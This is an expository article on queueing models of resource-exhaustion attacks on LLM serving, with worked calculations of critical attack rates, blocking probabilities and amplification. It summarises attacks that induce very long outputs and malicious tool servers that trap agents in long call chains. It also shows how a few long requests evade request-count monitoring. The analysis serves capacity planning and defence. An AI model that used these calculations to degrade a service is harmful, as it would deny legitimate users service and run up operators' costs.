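# Queueing models of resource-exhaustion attacks on language-model services

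## How a language-model service handles requests and how it is exhausted

In a resource-exhaustion attack, an attacker tries to make a computer service slow or unavailable for other people by giving it more work than its hardware can do. Website operators have dealt with such attacks, called denial of service, for decades. A language-model service runs a large language model (LLM) on shared graphics processors (GPUs) and answers many users at once. Its operator faces an added difficulty because one request can occupy the hardware for many times as long as another, and the two often can't be told apart when they arrive.

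Queueing theory is the branch of applied probability that studies work arriving at uncertain times and competing for limited capacity. Engineers developed it in the early twentieth century to decide how many lines a telephone exchange needed. Its use on language models is recent. In *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs*, Mitzenmacher and Shahout (2025) write that queueing researchers have largely not explored how to model these systems, and they list several features that fit the textbook models badly. Most of those features can be seen by following a single request through the service.

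### From arrival to the last token

A request's text reaches the model as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. If the hardware is full, the request waits in a queue until the scheduler, the program that picks what the GPU works on next, admits it. The model then processes the request in two phases.

In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the prompt. For every token, it computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses to relate later tokens to this one. The service stores them in GPU memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. In the second phase, decode, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time, since each depends on all those before it. Each new token adds a key and a value to the cache. The service frees this memory only when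 decode stops, which happens when the model emits an end marker or the answer reaches a maximum length.

Nie, Si and Zhou (2026) express this process as a simple rule in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*. A request with a prompt of *s* tokens holds *s* tokens' worth of cache at the end of prefill, *s* + *j* by the time the model has processed its *j*th output token, and nothing after the last one. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, Mitzenmacher and Shahout give a cache size of about 2.3 GB for a single request of 512 tokens, or roughly 4.5 MB per token. Many newer models store much less per token, but their caches still grow with every token and they accept much longer texts.

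The two phases strain different parts of the hardware. Prefill can process many prompt tokens in parallel, so the GPU's arithmetic speed limits it. In decode, the GPU fetches the model's parameters from memory at each step, and if it is serving one user, each transfer yields one token. Operators therefore batch many requests so that each transfer yields a token for every request in the batch. The maximum batch size depends heavily on how many KV caches fit in memory.

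In older batching, the GPU ran a fixed group of requests until the longest one finished. Continuous batching, introduced by the serving system Orca, regroups requests after every processing step, so a finished request leaves immediately and a waiting one takes its place. A short request therefore does not have to wait for a long one to finish, provided that both fit in memory.

That proviso is hard to check. A scheduler could reserve room for the longest possible answer at the start, which is safe but wastes most of the space. vLLM, a widely used serving system, instead allocates memory in small blocks as each answer grows. Mitzenmacher and Shahout report that it achieved two to four times the throughput of Orca and another earlier system at the same latency. But *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) points out that admitted requests keep accumulating memory,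 so admitting a request that fits now can cause an overflow later. The scheduler may then have to interrupt a running request to free its memory, which is called preemption.

### What a request costs

Two delays matter to the user. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average interval between tokens after that. Mitzenmacher and Shahout combine them in a formula for the response time, which in words is:

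response time = wait + prefill time + (number of output tokens × TPOT)

They use TTFT (time to first token) for the prefill time alone and count the wait separately. From here on, TTFT means the wait plus the prefill time, because a user cannot see where one ends and the other begins.

Suppose that prefill takes half a second and each output token takes 0.05 seconds. A request with a 90-token answer then stays in service for 5 seconds, and one with a 1,990-token answer stays for 100 seconds, even if the two prompts are equally long. Doubling the length of the prompt might add only another half second. The longer answer also fills more of the cache and occupies that space for longer. Some requests, such as one to summarise a long document in one line, spend most of their time in prefill instead. TPOT depends on the workload as well as the hardware, because a long prefill can slow the step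 for every request in the batch. This is one reason why schedulers now cut long prompts into chunks.

The service can count a prompt's tokens on arrival, but it doesn't know how long the answer will be until the model has finished generating it. Mitzenmacher and Shahout review methods that predict this length with a second language model, sort requests into ranges of length with a small classifier, or only rank them from short to long. Such predictions can cut average delays considerably, but the lighter predictors become less accurate for requests with highly variable execution times, and there is no reason to expect an attacker's requests to be easy to predict. A maximum output length limits the computation spent on each answer, but it has to be high enough for the longest answer a paying customer may want, so answer lengths can still vary widely below it.

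Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, widen the range further. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that these models may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum as simple as 2 + 3. A simple-looking request from an ordinary user can therefore require a lot of computation.

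### The parts of a queueing model

A queueing model leaves out most of this detail. It specifies how requests arrive, how many servers there are, how long a request occupies one, how many requests can wait, and in what order the servers take them. A server is anything that handles one request at a time. In a language-model service, it can be a whole GPU or one slot in the batch. Slots represent continuous batching more closely, since a GPU works on many requests at once, but a fixed number of slots still doesn't account for the growth in a request's memory use as it runs.

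Queueing models usually assume that requests arrive as a Poisson process, in which the chance of an arrival is the same in any short interval, whatever happened before. The arrival rate, λ, then describes the traffic completely. The number of arrivals still varies a good deal around its average. At an average of 4 requests per second, about one second in 55 has no arrivals, and about one in 20 has eight or more. Queues therefore form even in a service that is fast enough for its average traffic.

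Poisson arrivals describe requests reasonably well when they come from a large population of users who act independently and each send a request now and then. They work less well for a script that runs on a timer, or for a crowd reacting to the same news, whose bursts of requests cause longer waits than a Poisson model predicts. The assumption also makes attacks easier to model, because if legitimate and attack requests arrive as independent Poisson processes at rates λ_l and λ_a, the combined traffic is also a Poisson process, with rate λ_l + λ_a.

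Researchers abbreviate a simple model of this kind as M/M/1/K. Each M stands for "memoryless". The first means that requests arrive as a Poisson process, and the second means that service times follow an exponential distribution, so the time a request has already taken does not help predict how much remains. The 1 is the number of servers. K is the largest number of requests the system can hold, including the one in service, and the system refuses new requests when it is full. If K is omitted, the queue has unlimited room. Replacing the second M with a G allows service times of any distribution, which is often more realistic for language models. By default, the server takes requests in order of arrival.

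A relation that John Little proved in 1961 holds for almost all such models. In a system whose backlog is not growing without end, the average number of requests present, L, equals the arrival rate times the average time W that a request spends there:

L = λW

By Little's law, if 4 requests arrive per second and each stays for 5 seconds, 20 are present on average. The law does not require Poisson arrivals or any particular distribution of service times or order of service. It also holds for a single part of the system, such as the waiting queue or the batch. If the service refuses some requests, the arrival rate λ includes only those it admits.

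### Floods, trickles and surges

The service in that example has 20 requests in progress and room for more. An attacker can double that number with a flood of 4 more ordinary requests per second, or 240 a minute, each lasting 5 seconds. A trickle of one request every 5 seconds, or 12 a minute, has the same effect if each request lasts 100 seconds, since 0.2 requests per second × 100 seconds is also 20.

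The two may still affect other users differently. According to *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), earlier work on attacks reports latencies 7 to 10 times normal, but under continuous batching that delay falls largely on the attacker's own requests. Other users' shorter requests keep entering and leaving the batch alongside the long ones. This continues until the KV cache is too full to admit the next request in line, which then holds up every request behind it (head-of-line blocking). A trickle of long requests can therefore do almost no harm to other users over a wide range, then start to harm them rather quickly. The number of extra requests in progress does not show how close the service is to that point.

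A surge of legitimate requests can produce the same load as an attack. Zhang and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. They say that massive traffic at its launch, combined with reasoning that took more computation than expected, used up the available capacity and disrupted the service. They cite a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, so the diagnosis is thinly documented. The example is still apt because it combines the flood (more requests) with the trickle (more work in each).

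Extra requests raise the average response time equally whether they come from new customers or an attacker, and everyone in the queue waits longer. Mitzenmacher and Shahout reproduce the standard figures for a single server with Poisson arrivals, exponential service times that average one unit, and service in order of arrival. When the server is busy half of the time (a utilisation of 0.5), the average response time is 2 units. It rises to 10 units at a utilisation of 0.9 and 100 units at 0.99. Intent matters when counting refusals, because the operator wants to avoid refusing customers but loses nothing by refusing attack requests. The models therefore keep the arrival rates of customer requests (λ_l) and attack requests (λ_a) separate, even where the hardware processes both kinds of request in the same way.

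### Lost service and large bills

OWASP, a community-run project that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, first called this risk "model denial of service". Its entry under that name, *LLM04*, describes an attacker who consumes an exceptionally high amount of resources, which degrades service for other users and may lead to high costs. OWASP now calls the risk "unbounded consumption". *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines it as occurring when an application lets users carry out "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model. The risks it lists include denial of service, economic losses, model theft and degraded service.

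OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the entry keeps its name but moves from tenth to sixth, and its emphasis shifts from denial of service to cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation while spending almost nothing.

The category includes attacks that a queueing model cannot cover. Model theft, for example, can happen without slowing the service for anyone. The 2025 entry also lists "denial of wallet", which means running up a victim's bills, separately from floods of repeated requests and from resource-intensive queries. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, where they match unbounded consumption to the older web attacks of resource exhaustion and "economic DoS".

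The same traffic can delay or block requests or run up costs, depending largely on how the operator buys capacity. If the number of GPUs is fixed, excess work makes requests wait or get refused. An operator that rents more GPUs whenever the load rises can keep waits short, but it pays for the extra capacity and can do so only until its budget or the supply of GPUs runs out. A company that builds its product on someone else's model and pays by the token may also bear the cost, and its users may notice nothing.

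For availability, the models are used to calculate how many attack requests of a given kind can arrive per second before legitimate users wait too long or the service turns them away. The answer depends on the service's capacity, the rate and length of legitimate requests, and the longest wait or largest share of refusals that the operator will accept. The outer limit, which Nie and colleagues state in general terms, is the point where requests arrive faster than the service can complete them and the queue grows without bound. Response times of 10 and 100 units suggest that most users will have given up well before that point.

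## Load from two kinds of requests and the attack rate that uses up spare capacity

The simplest model of an attack leaves out the queue. It calculates the rate of attack requests at which the total work arriving equals the work the service can do.

### Offered load and headroom

Suppose a service has *c* slots, and each request holds one for a random service time S with mean E[S]. The offered load is the arrival rate λ times E[S]. By Little's law, this is the average number of slots the requests would occupy if the service never delayed or refused any.

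The loads of legitimate and attack requests simply add up. Dividing the total by the number of slots gives the utilisation:

ρ = (λ_l E[S_l] + λ_a E[S_a]) / c

The stability limit is ρ = 1, since above it an unlimited queue grows without bound. Setting ρ to 1 and solving for λ_a gives the critical attack rate:

critical attack rate = (c − λ_l E[S_l]) / E[S_a]

The numerator is the headroom, expressed here as the average number of slots that legitimate traffic leaves free. The denominator is the average time an attack request holds a slot. The formula uses only these means, so the spread of service times doesn't affect the limit, although it strongly affects how long people wait when the attack rate is below the limit.

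In an example service with 100 slots, legitimate requests arrive at 7 per second and hold a slot for 10 seconds each. They occupy 70 slots on average, so utilisation is 70% and the headroom is 30 slots. If each attack request holds a slot for 300 seconds, the critical attack rate is 30/300 = 0.1 per second, or 6 a minute. If attack requests last 10 seconds, like legitimate ones, the critical rate is 3 per second, or 180 a minute. The table gives the critical rate for the same service at three levels of legitimate traffic.

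| Legitimate requests per second | Headroom (slots) | Critical rate, 10-second attack requests | Critical rate, 100-second attack requests | Critical rate, 300-second attack requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 300 a minute | 30 a minute | 10 a minute |
| 7 | 30 | 180 a minute | 18 a minute | 6 a minute |
| 9 | 10 | 60 a minute | 6 a minute | 2 a minute |

Exceeding the critical rate by a few long requests a minute makes the queue grow quickly. If the attacker sends 9 of the 300-second requests a minute instead of 6, the offered load is 70 + 45 = 115 slots. With an unlimited queue and service in order of arrival, the service then completes about 6.2 of the 7.15 requests that arrive each second, and the queue grows by about 56 requests a minute. Roughly 98% of the added requests are legitimate, because legitimate requests make up that share of arrivals and both kinds wait in the same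 queue.

The critical rate is a sustained average, and long requests take time to build up. At 6 a minute, the number of attack requests in progress rises by one every 10 seconds and takes five minutes to reach 30. The flood of 10-second requests reaches 30 in 10 seconds. After the attacks stop, the flood's requests finish within 10 seconds, while the last long request occupies its slot for another five minutes.

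### Why a count of requests misses the attack

The service in the example normally receives 420 requests a minute. The flood raises this to 600, a 43% increase that any monitoring system should detect. The six long requests raise it only to 426. Under Poisson arrivals, the number of legitimate requests in a minute has a standard deviation of about 20, so six more is well within the ordinary variation. The long requests make up 1.4% of all requests but 30% of the load. An operator who tracks occupied slots rather than request counts sees the average rise from 70 to 100 in both attacks.

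The load can also rise with no change in the number of requests. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies an image-classification service in which a small model on the user's device handles the images it is confident about and sends the rest to a larger model in the cloud. About 46% of ordinary images go to the cloud, while nearly all of the attacker's images do, because the attacker has altered them to make the small model unsure. The service received a fixed total of 50 requests per second, and the cloud could process about 36.5. Ordinary traffic alone would use 63% of that capacity. Using the same kind of calculation as above, Gu and colleagues found that the cloud reaches its limit when half of the requests come from the attacker.

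The attacker needs such a large share because an altered image creates at most 2.17 times the expected cloud work of an ordinary one. In the 100-slot example, an attack request requires 30 times the work of a legitimate one, so the attacker could reach the limit by replacing only about 1.5% of the legitimate requests with long ones, keeping the total rate at 7 requests per second.

### Amplification and its units

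Amplification is the work of an attack request relative to an ordinary one. In the slot model, it is E[S_a] / E[S_l], which is 30 in the example. The service has room for 3 more ordinary requests per second, and dividing by 30 gives the critical rate of 0.1 per second. If ρ_l is the utilisation from legitimate traffic alone, the critical attack rate as a fraction of the legitimate arrival rate is:

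(1 − ρ_l) / (amplification × ρ_l)

A service at 70% utilisation therefore runs out of spare capacity when attack requests reach 43% of its normal traffic if the amplification is 1, or 1.4% if it is 30.

Papers on attacks report large amplification factors, but these factors often measure something other than the time a request holds a slot. *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack called AutoDoS, which makes models write very long answers. Its headline figure of more than 250 times is for latency, which rose from 0.586 to 147.3 seconds for the model Ministral on a server that simulated many simultaneous requests. The increase was about 105 times for Qwen, 104 times for Llama and 20 times for Gemma. Output length grew much less, by a factor of more than 7 in general and 8 to 10 for the GPT models, while GPU memory use rose by up to 16 times. The paper also reports a collapse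 in throughput, but those figures are one divided by the latency, so they add no separate evidence.

Latency includes waiting time, which results from congestion and is not part of the work a request brings. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that total access time rose from 15.4 to 277.2 seconds under attack, while the share spent waiting rose from 12.0% to 42.4%. Subtracting the wait leaves about 13.6 seconds before and 160 seconds after, an increase of roughly 12 times, which is much closer to the growth in output length. The critical rate given by the formula depends heavily on which amplification is used. In the 100-slot example, an amplification of 12 gives a critical rate of 15 a minute, while 250 gives less than one a minute.

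Agents can produce much larger increases. An agent is a language model that calls outside tools, such as a search engine, as it works through a task. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested malicious tool servers that draw an agent into a long chain of calls but still let it finish the task. They report that the number of output tokens per query rose by 66 to 658 times across six models and two sets of tasks.

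These ratios depend heavily on how short the ordinary answer was. Mistral Large had the factor of 658, going from 87 tokens to 57,255, while Seed-32B had the smallest factor, going from 1,298 tokens to 85,037. The attack on Seed-32B put far more work on the service, even though its amplification was a tenth as large. Mistral Large's 57,255 tokens was the lowest total under attack in any of the twelve combinations of model and task set. An operator needs the absolute service time of an attack request to calculate a critical rate, and a ratio helps only if its baseline resembles the operator's own traffic.

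Energy use rose by about 100 to 560 times in the same experiments, but these increases didn't closely match the increases in token count. Llama-3.3-70B used 315 times as many tokens and 561 times as much energy on one task set, while Mistral Large used 658 times as many tokens and 535 times as much energy on the other. Token count is probably the best proxy for slot time among the quantities in these two papers, as long as decode takes up most of the request's time and the time per output token stays steady.

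The definition of a request also matters for agents. Zhou and colleagues limited each generation to 16,384 tokens, but one user query could trigger many generations, so totals still exceeded 57,000 tokens. An operator can treat the whole task as one arrival or each model call as a separate arrival. Both give the same load if the arrival rate and service time refer to the same unit, and if the service time excludes periods when the agent is waiting for a tool and holds no slot.

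### Comparing damage with ordinary traffic

Amplification compares the work in two requests, but the operator cares about the damage to other users. Ben-Porat, Bremler-Barr and Levy (2008, *Evaluating the Vulnerability of Network Mechanisms to Sophisticated DDoS Attacks*) point out that engineers designed computer systems for decades on the assumption that all users want to improve their own performance, whereas an attacker only wants to make performance worse for others. (DDoS stands for distributed denial of service, an attack sent from many machines at once.) Their vulnerability measure compares the performance loss that malicious users cause with the loss that the same amount of ordinary traffic would cause. If the two are equal, the attacker gains nothing by choosing requests carefully.

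How much more damage long requests do than ordinary ones depends on whether the operator measures occupied slots or waiting time. In the 100-slot example, six extra ordinary requests a minute raise utilisation from 70% to 71%, while six extra long ones raise it to 100%. The long requests therefore occupy 30 times as many slots, which equals the amplification. The ratio of waiting times has no upper limit, because the average wait grows without bound as utilisation approaches 100%, while the wait at 71% stays small.

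The journal version, *Vulnerability of network mechanisms to sophisticated DDoS attacks* (2013), applies the measure to queues and to hash tables, which store items at computed addresses so they can be found quickly. Two common designs, open and closed hash tables, perform equally well in ordinary tests, but the closed design is much more vulnerable to attack. Good performance under normal traffic is therefore weak evidence that a system will perform well under attack. When a queue controls access to the hash table, regular users can suffer slow service or none at all even after the attack has ended.

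In *SurgeProtector*, Atre, Sadok and colleagues (2022) propose a related measure for network equipment called the displacement factor, which is the innocent traffic an attack displaces divided by the traffic the attacker sends. In their example, the equipment is already at capacity with packets that each take 2 units of work, so one attack packet that takes 10 units forces it to drop 5 innocent ones. They show that this factor has no upper bound when packets are served in order of arrival, and cite a 2019 attack on a software switch that reached 12,000.

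The displacement factor depends on how much spare capacity is left. A 300-second request takes up as much slot time as 30 ordinary requests, but it displaces hardly any of them while the 100-slot service has free slots.

### Several queues instead of one

A large service has many GPUs, often each with its own queue, and a load balancer may send every new request to the shortest queue. Fu and Modiano (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of Volume-based Network DoS Attacks*, derived the minimum attack rate for such a system. In their model, an attack succeeds if the backlog of legitimate requests at some server grows in proportion to time, so the system never serves some fraction of those requests.

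Overloading a single server usually isn't enough. Its queue grows, the load balancer sends legitimate requests elsewhere, and the attacker ends up filling a queue that nobody else uses. To block users, the attacker has to overload every server that those users can reach. Fu and Modiano therefore look at groups of servers and calculate the spare capacity of each:

spare capacity of a group = total service rate of the group − arrival rate from users who can reach only that group

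They prove that an attack can succeed if and only if some group of servers has users confined to it and the attacker can send that group requests at a rate above its spare capacity. Attack traffic to each server counts only up to that server's service rate, since an attacker can't take away more capacity than the server has. In one of their examples, three groups have spare capacities of 10, 13 and 9, and the attacker can send them traffic that counts at rates of 9, 14 and 12, so an attack can succeed against the second and third groups but not the first.

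If every user can reach every server, the only group that matters is the whole system, so the total headroom sets the minimum rate, as in the single-pool formula. Splitting the 100 slots among ten GPUs then leaves the critical rate at 6 long requests a minute. But suppose some customers need a model that runs on only two of those GPUs, and their requests alone occupy 18 of the 20 slots there. That leaves 2 spare slots, so one 300-second request every two and a half minutes is enough to reach the limit for those customers, even though the service still has plenty of free slots on the other GPUs.

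Once the attack rate into such a group exceeds its spare capacity, the legitimate backlog grows in this way no matter how the load balancer routes legitimate requests. The proof needs them to join the shortest queue only to show that an attack below the threshold cannot cause this growth. The result also assumes that the servers don't give legitimate requests priority, which would require telling the two kinds apart.

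Fu and Modiano assume jobs of equal size and unlimited queues. They write that extending the model to varying sizes is straightforward, but varying sizes make the "shortest" queue a less reliable choice for a language-model service. Five requests of 300 seconds each make a shorter queue than ten requests of 10 seconds each, yet contain 15 times as much work. A load balancer that only counts requests would send the next request to the slower queue, where it could wait for minutes while the service as a whole is well below its stability limit.

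### Assumptions behind the critical rate

The formula assumes that service times don't change with load, but in continuous batching they do. More requests in the batch, and longer ones, can slow each processing step for every request. Suppose that filling all 100 slots makes every request take 20% longer. Legitimate traffic then occupies 84 slots instead of 70, each attack request holds its slot for 360 seconds, and the critical rate falls from 6 a minute to 2.7. The rate falls by more than half because the slowdown both leaves fewer spare slots and lengthens the attack requests.

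The tool-call experiments suggest that the slowdown can be much larger. Zhou and colleagues ran a fixed, harmless workload alongside the attack on a machine with eight GPUs. The harmless workload's throughput fell by about half, and by 65% in the worst case they highlight. Peak use of the KV cache was between 35% and 74%, so memory was not full. They used a simulated agent with simple tasks and held the number of simultaneous queries at 25, so the effect may differ in size on a commercial service. But if the legitimate requests in the 100-slot example took twice as long, they alone would need 140 slots. Service times measured under light load will make the critical rate look too high, so it is better to measure them near full load.

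Long requests also take up more of the KV cache than short ones, so memory can run out while slots are still free. The formula leaves this out because it counts every running request as one slot. In the AutoDoS tests, eight simultaneous attack requests crashed the server, while 64 ordinary ones used about 45% of its memory. If memory use grows in proportion to the number of requests, each attack request used as much memory as about 18 ordinary ones.

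Legitimate traffic also varies, and when there is little spare capacity, small changes in traffic have a large effect on the critical rate. An operator who uses the daily average of 7 requests per second in the formula gets a critical rate of 6 long requests a minute. In a busy hour with 9 requests per second, the actual critical rate is 2 a minute. At 10 requests per second, legitimate traffic alone fills all 100 slots.

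## When a finite queue turns legitimate requests away

Real services limit how many requests can wait and refuse new ones when the queue is full. A user whose request is refused usually sees an error message. The blocking probability is the fraction of arriving requests that are refused this way. Refusals begin well before an attack reaches the critical rate, because random variation in traffic sometimes fills the queue even when the service has spare capacity on average.

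### Blocking with a single server

The M/M/1/K queue has one server and room for K requests, including the one being served. Let λ be the total arrival rate, μ the rate at which a busy server completes requests, and ρ = λ/μ. Let p_n be the fraction of time when exactly n requests are present.

Whenever the number present rises from n to n + 1, it has to fall back to n before it can make the same step up again. Over a long period, steps up and steps down between these two levels therefore happen equally often. Steps up happen at rate λp_n and steps down at rate μp_(n+1), which gives:

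λp_n = μp_(n+1)

So p_(n+1) = ρp_n, and by repetition p_n = ρ^n p_0. The fractions for all levels from 0 to K have to add up to 1, which makes p_0 equal to (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ^(K+1)). The system is full when K requests are present, so:

blocking probability = p_K = (1 − ρ)ρ^K / (1 − ρ^(K+1))

At ρ = 1 this expression becomes 0/0, but the balance equation shows that all K + 1 levels are equally likely, so the blocking probability is 1/(K + 1). The table gives results for systems with room for 10 and 100 requests.

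| Utilisation (ρ) | Blocking, K = 10 | Blocking, K = 100 | 1 − 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.3% | practically 0 | – |
| 0.9 | 5.1% | 0.0003% | – |
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 19% | 17% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The share of requests refused rises gradually with utilisation (ρ), with no sudden jump at ρ = 1. With room for 10 requests, the service already refuses about one in 43 at a utilisation of 0.8, and an attack that pushes utilisation from 0.9 to 1 less than doubles the share refused. An operator watching only for a collapse would miss this gradual increase.

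The last column gives the loss in heavy overload. The server is then almost never idle, so it completes μ of the λ requests that arrive per second and refuses the rest, a fraction 1 − μ/λ = 1 − 1/ρ. This fraction doesn't depend on K, so raising K prevents hardly any losses far above the stability limit, though it prevents nearly all of them below it.

### Why both kinds of request lose the same share

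The formula gives the fraction of time the system is full. If requests arrive as a Poisson process, this is also the fraction of requests refused, because Poisson arrivals come at random, regardless of what is happening inside the system. Queueing theorists call this property PASTA, for "Poisson arrivals see time averages". If legitimate and attack requests are both Poisson, the property applies to each separately, so the system refuses the same fraction of each.

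Suppose a server completes 10 requests per second, and 7 legitimate and 8 attack requests arrive per second, all of the same average length. Utilisation is 1.5. With K = 10, the server refuses 34% of all requests, or about 2.4 legitimate and 2.7 attack requests per second. If the attacker doubles its rate to 16, utilisation rises to 2.3 and the server refuses about 57%, but it still completes about 3 legitimate requests per second. Under this model, an attacker can never shut legitimate users out entirely, and it has to keep multiplying its traffic to reduce their completions further. Reducing legitimate completions to a tenth of their normal rate would take a utilisation of 10, or 93 attack requests per second.

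Legitimate and attack requests can be lost at the same rate even when their service times differ. *Performance Modeling and Analysis of Network Firewalls* (Salah, Elbadawi and Boutaba, 2012) models a firewall that compares each incoming packet with a list of rules, one by one, until it finds a match. Normal packets matched the first rule and took about 2.7 microseconds. Attack packets matched rule 5,000 and took about 253 microseconds, 94 times as long. Both waited in a buffer with room for 512 packets. The model merges the two flows into one Poisson stream and assigns each flow the loss rate of the merged stream.

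The 10,000 normal packets per second alone used less than 3% of the processor. Salah and colleagues found that the firewall saturated when the attack reached about 4,000 packets per second, where the offered load reaches 1, and that normal throughput declined gradually beyond that rate. The critical-rate formula puts saturation at about 3,850 attack packets per second. At 8,000, the offered load is a little over 2, so the firewall should drop about half of the normal packets even though they need little processor time.

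Throughput and losses on real machines closely matched the model. Measured delays followed the same curve but were longer, partly because they included time spent in the sending and receiving machines and the network between them. The normal test traffic ran at a constant rate, so the agreement is some evidence that the equal-loss rule can work outside strictly Poisson conditions. Salah and colleagues warn that real network traffic tends to come in bursts, which they would study by simulation.

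### Slots with no waiting room

A language-model service that runs many requests at once needs a formula for several servers. The simplest version has *c* slots and no queue, so the service refuses any request that finds every slot busy. The same balance argument applies, except that *n* busy slots complete requests *n* times as fast as one does. This gives the formula known as Erlang B, after A. K. Erlang, the Danish engineer who published it in 1917. If A is the offered load, then:

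B(c, A) = (A^c / c!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^c / c!)

The factorials get enormous for large services, so in practice people calculate it one slot at a time. Start with B = 1 for zero slots, then apply:

B(n, A) = A·B(n − 1, A) / (n + A·B(n − 1, A))

At an offered load of 4.5, the blocking probability is 0.82 with one slot, 0.65 with two, 0.49 with three and 0.0105 with 10. A service with 10 slots therefore loses about 1% of requests even though the average load is less than half its capacity. With 100 slots, the same recursion gives a blocking probability of 1% at a load of about 84 and 7.6% at a load of 100.

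The larger service can run much closer to full because its traffic varies less relative to its size. This changes the earlier conclusion about splitting 100 slots among ten GPUs. An even split doesn't change the total headroom, but if each GPU receives a tenth of the traffic and can't pass requests to the others, a total load of 70 slots makes the service turn away 7.9% of requests even without an attack. With the same load, a single pool of 100 slots turns away 0.014%. The ten GPUs work as a single pool only if the load balancer sends each request to a GPU with a free slot.

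### Why only the mean service time counts

Erlang B is useful for modeling attacks because the blocking probability depends on the distribution of service times only through the mean. Fixed, exponential and extremely uneven service times with the same mean all give the same blocking probability, provided that arrivals are Poisson. *Erlang Loss Model with Energy Constrained Servers* (2026) extends the result to servers that also need time to recharge, where blocking depends on the service and charging times only through their means. The proof uses the fact that combinations of exponential stages can approximate any service-time distribution as closely as desired.

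Legitimate and attack requests together form one Poisson stream with a very uneven mixture of service times. The operator can add the two offered loads and use the total as A, without describing the mixture.

This no longer holds once requests can wait. In a single-server queue, for example, the blocking probability generally depends on how much service times vary, and the M/M/1/K figures are exact only for exponential service times. Erlang B also assumes that the time a request takes doesn't depend on how many others are running. In the earlier example, the 20% slowdown alone would raise the legitimate load from 70 slots to 84 and losses to about 1%.

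### The service threshold

Most operators would consider their service broken long before it loses 7.6% of requests. The service threshold is the utilisation at which losses or waits exceed the operator's target. For 100 slots and a loss target of 1%, the threshold is 0.84.

Legitimate traffic in the example occupies 70 slots on average, 14 below the threshold. If attack requests last 300 seconds each, a rate of 14/300 = 0.047 requests per second, or 2.8 a minute, is enough to reach the threshold. That is less than half the critical rate of 6 a minute. The table shows what happens as the attack grows.

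| 300-second attack requests per minute | Offered load (slots) | Blocking probability | Legitimate requests refused per minute, of 420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.014% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.4% | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | 84 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 4 | 90 | 2.7% | 11 |
| 6 | 100 | 7.6% | 32 |
| 9 | 115 | 17% | 70 |

A flood of 84 ten-second requests a minute also reaches the threshold, since it adds the same 14 slots of load. With a stricter loss target of 0.1%, the threshold falls to about 75 slots, and the service can tolerate only about one long attack request a minute. In a busy hour with 9 legitimate requests per second, this traffic alone causes losses of 2.7%, so the service already misses the 1% target.

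### Requests that don't arrive at random or fit in one slot

An attacker has no reason to send requests as a Poisson process. Suppose it always keeps 30 requests in progress, replacing each one as soon as it finishes. Ordinary software processing a large batch of documents can do the same. The attack requests then hold 30 slots permanently, so the service no longer refuses both kinds of request equally. All the refusals fall on legitimate users, who have the other 70 slots. Under the Erlang B formula, the service refuses 9.0% of their requests, compared with 7.6% when the attack offers the same load as a Poisson stream.

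Steady occupation can sometimes hurt legitimate users less than randomly arriving attack requests do. If the attacker holds 14 slots permanently, legitimate users have 86 slots for a load of 70 and lose about 0.8% of their requests, slightly less than the 1% in the table. A fixed number of attack requests removes one source of random peaks, and at low attack loads this outweighs the fact that none of the attack requests are turned away. Attack requests that arrive in bursts usually increase the loss. They block each other more often, but they also fill the service more often than their average rate suggests, unless it is already saturated.

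The equal-loss rule also fails when some requests need more room than others. In *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models*, Zukerman (2013) gives the example of a link with two channels. Voice calls need one channel and video calls need both, so a video call can start only when the link is empty. With the arrival rates and call lengths in his example, the link refuses 42.5% of voice calls and 70% of video calls. Blocking still depends on call durations only through their means, even when a few calls last far longer than the rest.

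For a language model, the corresponding difference is in memory. A request with a very long prompt needs a lot of KV cache before it can start, so a nearly full service will turn it away more often than an ordinary request. This favours legitimate users if the attacker sends the long prompts. A short prompt that leads to a very long answer looks like any other short request when it arrives, so the service won't turn it away more often unless it reserves memory for the answer in advance.

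### SYN floods

The SYN flood, an attack on the way computers open network connections, is the closest precedent for a few requests occupying limited places for a long time. To open a connection, a client sends a short message called a SYN. The server replies and reserves a place for the half-open connection until the client confirms. In a SYN flood, the client never confirms, so the server holds the place until a timer runs out.

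Bekravi, Jamali and Shaker (2012), in *Defense against SYN-Flood Denial of Service Attacks Based on Learning Automata*, model this with two independent Poisson streams that share *m* places. Regular requests hold a place for an exponentially distributed time, and no connection can stay half-open longer than *h*. They use the Linux values of *m* = 128 and *h* = 75 seconds as a reference. In their simulations, 10 regular requests arrive per second, with a mean holding time of 0.01 seconds.

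Erlang B applies directly to this mixture of random and fixed holding times. Regular traffic occupies 0.1 places on average, but each attack request holds a place 7,500 times as long as a regular one. The server refuses 1% of connections when the offered load reaches about 111 places, which takes only 1.5 attack requests per second. If attack requests arrive as often as regular ones, at 10 per second, the offered load is 750 places and the server refuses about 83% of all connections.

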